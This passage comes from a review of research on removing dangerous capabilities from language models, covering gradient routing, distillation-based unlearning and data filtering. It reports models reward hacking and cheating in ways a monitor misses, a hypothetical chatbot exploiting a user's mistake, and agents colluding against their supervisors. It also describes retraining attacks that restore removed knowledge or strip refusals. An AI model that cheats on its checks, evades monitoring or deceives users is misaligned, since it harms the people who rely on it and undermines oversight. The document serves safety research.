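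### Applying gradient routing to a tendency

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used gradient routing on a tendency to cheat. Models sometimes learn to exploit flaws in a task's automatic marking instead of solving the task. The researchers used a monitor that could detect one kind of cheating but not others. When they penalised an 8-billion-parameter model for the cheating the monitor caught, the model stopped cheating that way, but on about 26% of attempts it cheated in a way the monitor missed.

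They then let the flagged attempts change only a set of added weights and deleted those weights after training. Cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the share of problems the model solved honestly rose by about 16 percentage points from before training. Because the monitor never affected the reward, evading it earned the model no extra reward.

In a single run with a 32-billion-parameter model, the trained version did not cheat even when told to, while the untrained version cheated on about 30% of tasks. Ward and colleagues present this as evidence about what the model tends to do. A model that always tries an honest solution may still be able to cheat, so the result doesn't show that training removed the ability.

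### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Methods that act during training cannot help a developer whose model is already trained. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to make ordinary unlearning last. They began with an ideal case, in which they trained one small model on English and Korean and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions, including its poor predictions of Korean text, until the two behaved almost identically.

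But the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. When a new model with random starting weights copied the same predictions, it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. So even perfect imitation of a model that lacks an ability doesn't remove the ability from weights that already contain it.

Lee and colleagues applied the usual unlearning methods to a model, then trained a new model to copy its outputs, which is called *distillation*. The new model learned what the unlearned model still did, but not the ability that remained hidden in its weights. This made several unlearning methods far harder to reverse.

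Distilling into an entirely new model costs a lot of computing, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The model is unchanged when α is 0 and starts again from random weights when α and β are both 1. Raising α made the lost ability harder to restore but increased the computing needed for the repair. At its strongest, the method made the model as resistant to relearning as perfect data filtering did, using 60% to 80% of the computing that full retraining would take. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

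Results were weaker on a more realistic test. The researchers removed hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. The knowledge became harder to restore, but the model's score on general knowledge was 4.88% lower. The researchers attribute the lower score to repairing the model with only 0.015% as much text as its original training used. Companies already distil large models into cheaper ones, so adding an unlearning step first would cost them little extra.

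### Why virology separates and guessing the writer does not

Before using any of these methods, a developer has to identify examples of the capability. This is feasible for virology, because a small share of documents contains most of the specialised knowledge, and their vocabulary makes them recognisable. Leaving those documents out does little harm to the model's other abilities, since knowing how a virus spreads doesn't help it predict a recipe or a rental contract. The facts are also specific enough that a model can't easily infer them from the rest of its training data.

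The skill of inferring things about a writer isn't confined to a comparable set of documents, because every text has an author and inferring something about that author usually helps to predict the next words. A filter could remove passages that discuss how teenagers write, but the model would still learn this from text written by teenagers.

Gradient routing has the same problem. If text that exercises user modelling is allowed to change only the weights set aside for deletion, nearly everything the model learns will be stored there. Ghosal and colleagues' design separates information by how many sources share it, so a skill that helps with every article should end up in the neurons that are always active.

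Their design might still remove one part of user modelling. If the developer treated each Reddit user as a separate source, switching off one user's neurons could delete what the model had memorised of that person's posts, and perhaps stop it from recognising their writing. But the model could still infer the age of someone it had never encountered, such as the loan-letter user.

Distillation could remove user modelling only if the model being copied had stopped using it. In Andreas's toy encyclopedia, after five statements from set A, a model that tracks the author gives a probability of about 98% that the next statement will also come from set A, while a model that doesn't gives only 50%. A new model can't copy the 98% prediction without learning to track the author too. It could copy the other model without learning this, but its predictions would be much worse.

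Developers can remove some skills as well as knowledge. Korean and Lisp are both skills, and Lee and colleagues also removed multiplication and division from a small model while keeping most of its ability to add and subtract. Their examples included word problems, so the model could not rely on spotting a multiplication sign.

As with virology, a developer can pick out the training examples that use these skills, and the model can do most other things without them. For example, a model doesn't need Korean to predict an English sentence. How cleanly a capability can be removed therefore depends less on whether it is knowledge or a skill than on how much of the training text uses it. The evidence for this comes from small models and, for arithmetic, from artificial problems that the researchers had already sorted by type.

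Ward and colleagues' results are a stronger challenge, because a model can cheat in many kinds of task and their monitor recognised only some of the cheating. A developer might use the same approach against the misuse of a user model. In the loan letter example, a monitor could flag replies that steer the user towards the five-year loan without correcting the mistake about interest. Training on those replies could then change only weights that the developer later deletes. The chatbot would still infer what the user believes and, if the method worked, would lose the tendency to exploit that inference. This would be much closer to the request in the reply to Casper than removing user modelling would be, but it remains untested.

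### Cyber skills, persuasion and deception

Cyber skills can be partly separated from a model's other abilities. Descriptions of particular attacks and weaknesses appear in specialised text that a filter can recognise. Roland and colleagues isolated cybersecurity about as well as filtering did, but they measured how well their models predicted cybersecurity research papers, not whether the models could break into computer systems.

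Attacking software takes much of the same skill as writing it. To repair a program, a model has to work out how the program behaves on input its author did not expect, and an attacker has to do the same. A model might also put together an attack from ordinary textbooks, none of which is dangerous by itself. Filtering out specialised material could make attacks harder and slower for a model that programs well, but the model could still learn about a particular system if someone supplied the documentation. Removing the rest of its skill at attacking software would probably make it a worse programmer.

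Persuasion is closer to user modelling. Advertisements, job applications, reviews, speeches and newspaper columns all try to persuade someone, as does the letter to the bank. Filtering manuals for fraudsters out of the training data might remove some specialised techniques, but removing the general ability to choose an argument that suits the reader would mean leaving out a large share of what people write. Users also want help with persuasion, and a chatbot without this ability would write a poor loan application.

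A model's ability to deceive is different from its tendency to deceive. The ability depends on tracking what another person believes and what would change their mind. Models need the same skills to follow a detective story, explain a misunderstanding or recognise a scam. These skills would be hard to remove for the same reasons that belief inference is.

The tendency to deceive is a more realistic target. Tang and Khanna nearly eliminated one form of it in models that could still recognise the pressure to deceive, but ten steps of contrary training brought it back. Ward and colleagues' method acts earlier, during the training in which a bad tendency develops, and might produce a more lasting change. To find out, they would need to retrain their models to cheat and compare how much training that takes with how much it takes for a model that had never learned to cheat.

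Nguyen also warns that, even when no user is involved, AI agents that are good at modelling other minds could exploit one another or secretly cooperate against the people supervising them. Nguyen did not test any of the suggested remedies, such as unlearning.

### Removal as a safeguard and as one layer among several

The case for removal as a safeguard is strongest for models that anyone can download. The developer can't monitor how people use them or recall the copies, and users can train a model to stop refusing. If the model never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the copies people download will lack that knowledge too.

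O'Brien and colleagues think attackers may find it harder to get good training data than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, even though they contain fairly harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material. The researchers also concede that 10,000 steps of retraining is not much, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many more. Their attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the model's original training.

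Removal could also help a company that keeps its model private. If many different attempts at retraining fail to restore a dangerous capability, the company has evidence that the model lacks the capability and isn't just refusing to use it. Roland and colleagues argue that removing a capability protects better against jailbreaks than training a model to refuse.

The developers of these methods mostly describe them as one layer of defence. Shilov and colleagues expect that their model, like a filtered one, could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and they recommend using other protections alongside their method. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend combining filtering with other defences. Their experiments, and those of Roland's and Ghosal's groups, stopped before the post-training that turns a model into a chatbot. Roland and colleagues say this stage could strengthen or weaken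 the separation between modules.

Removal also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to want it, which is why access limits matter. A virologist working on a vaccine needs some of the same facts as someone planning an attack. Roland and colleagues' modules would let a company give the two people different versions of the same model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users of a filtered model access to a database of the missing information, which would take advantage of the model's ability to use what is in its prompt.

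Both arrangements depend on the company keeping control of the model or the database. If a company released a model with the virology module switched off, anyone who downloaded it could switch the module back on. To prevent this, the company would have to delete the module before release, but then vaccine researchers who used the downloaded version wouldn't have it either.

The two positions are compatible for separable knowledge such as specialised virology. Filtering makes the knowledge hard to restore, and access limits and monitoring cover some of what filtering misses. For persuasion, deception and user modelling, no one has shown that removal works, so protection depends almost entirely on the other safeguards. Some of those safeguards need the same ability that worries people. For example, a monitor could detect that a chatbot was exploiting the loan-letter user's mistake about interest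 only if it could infer that the user had made one.
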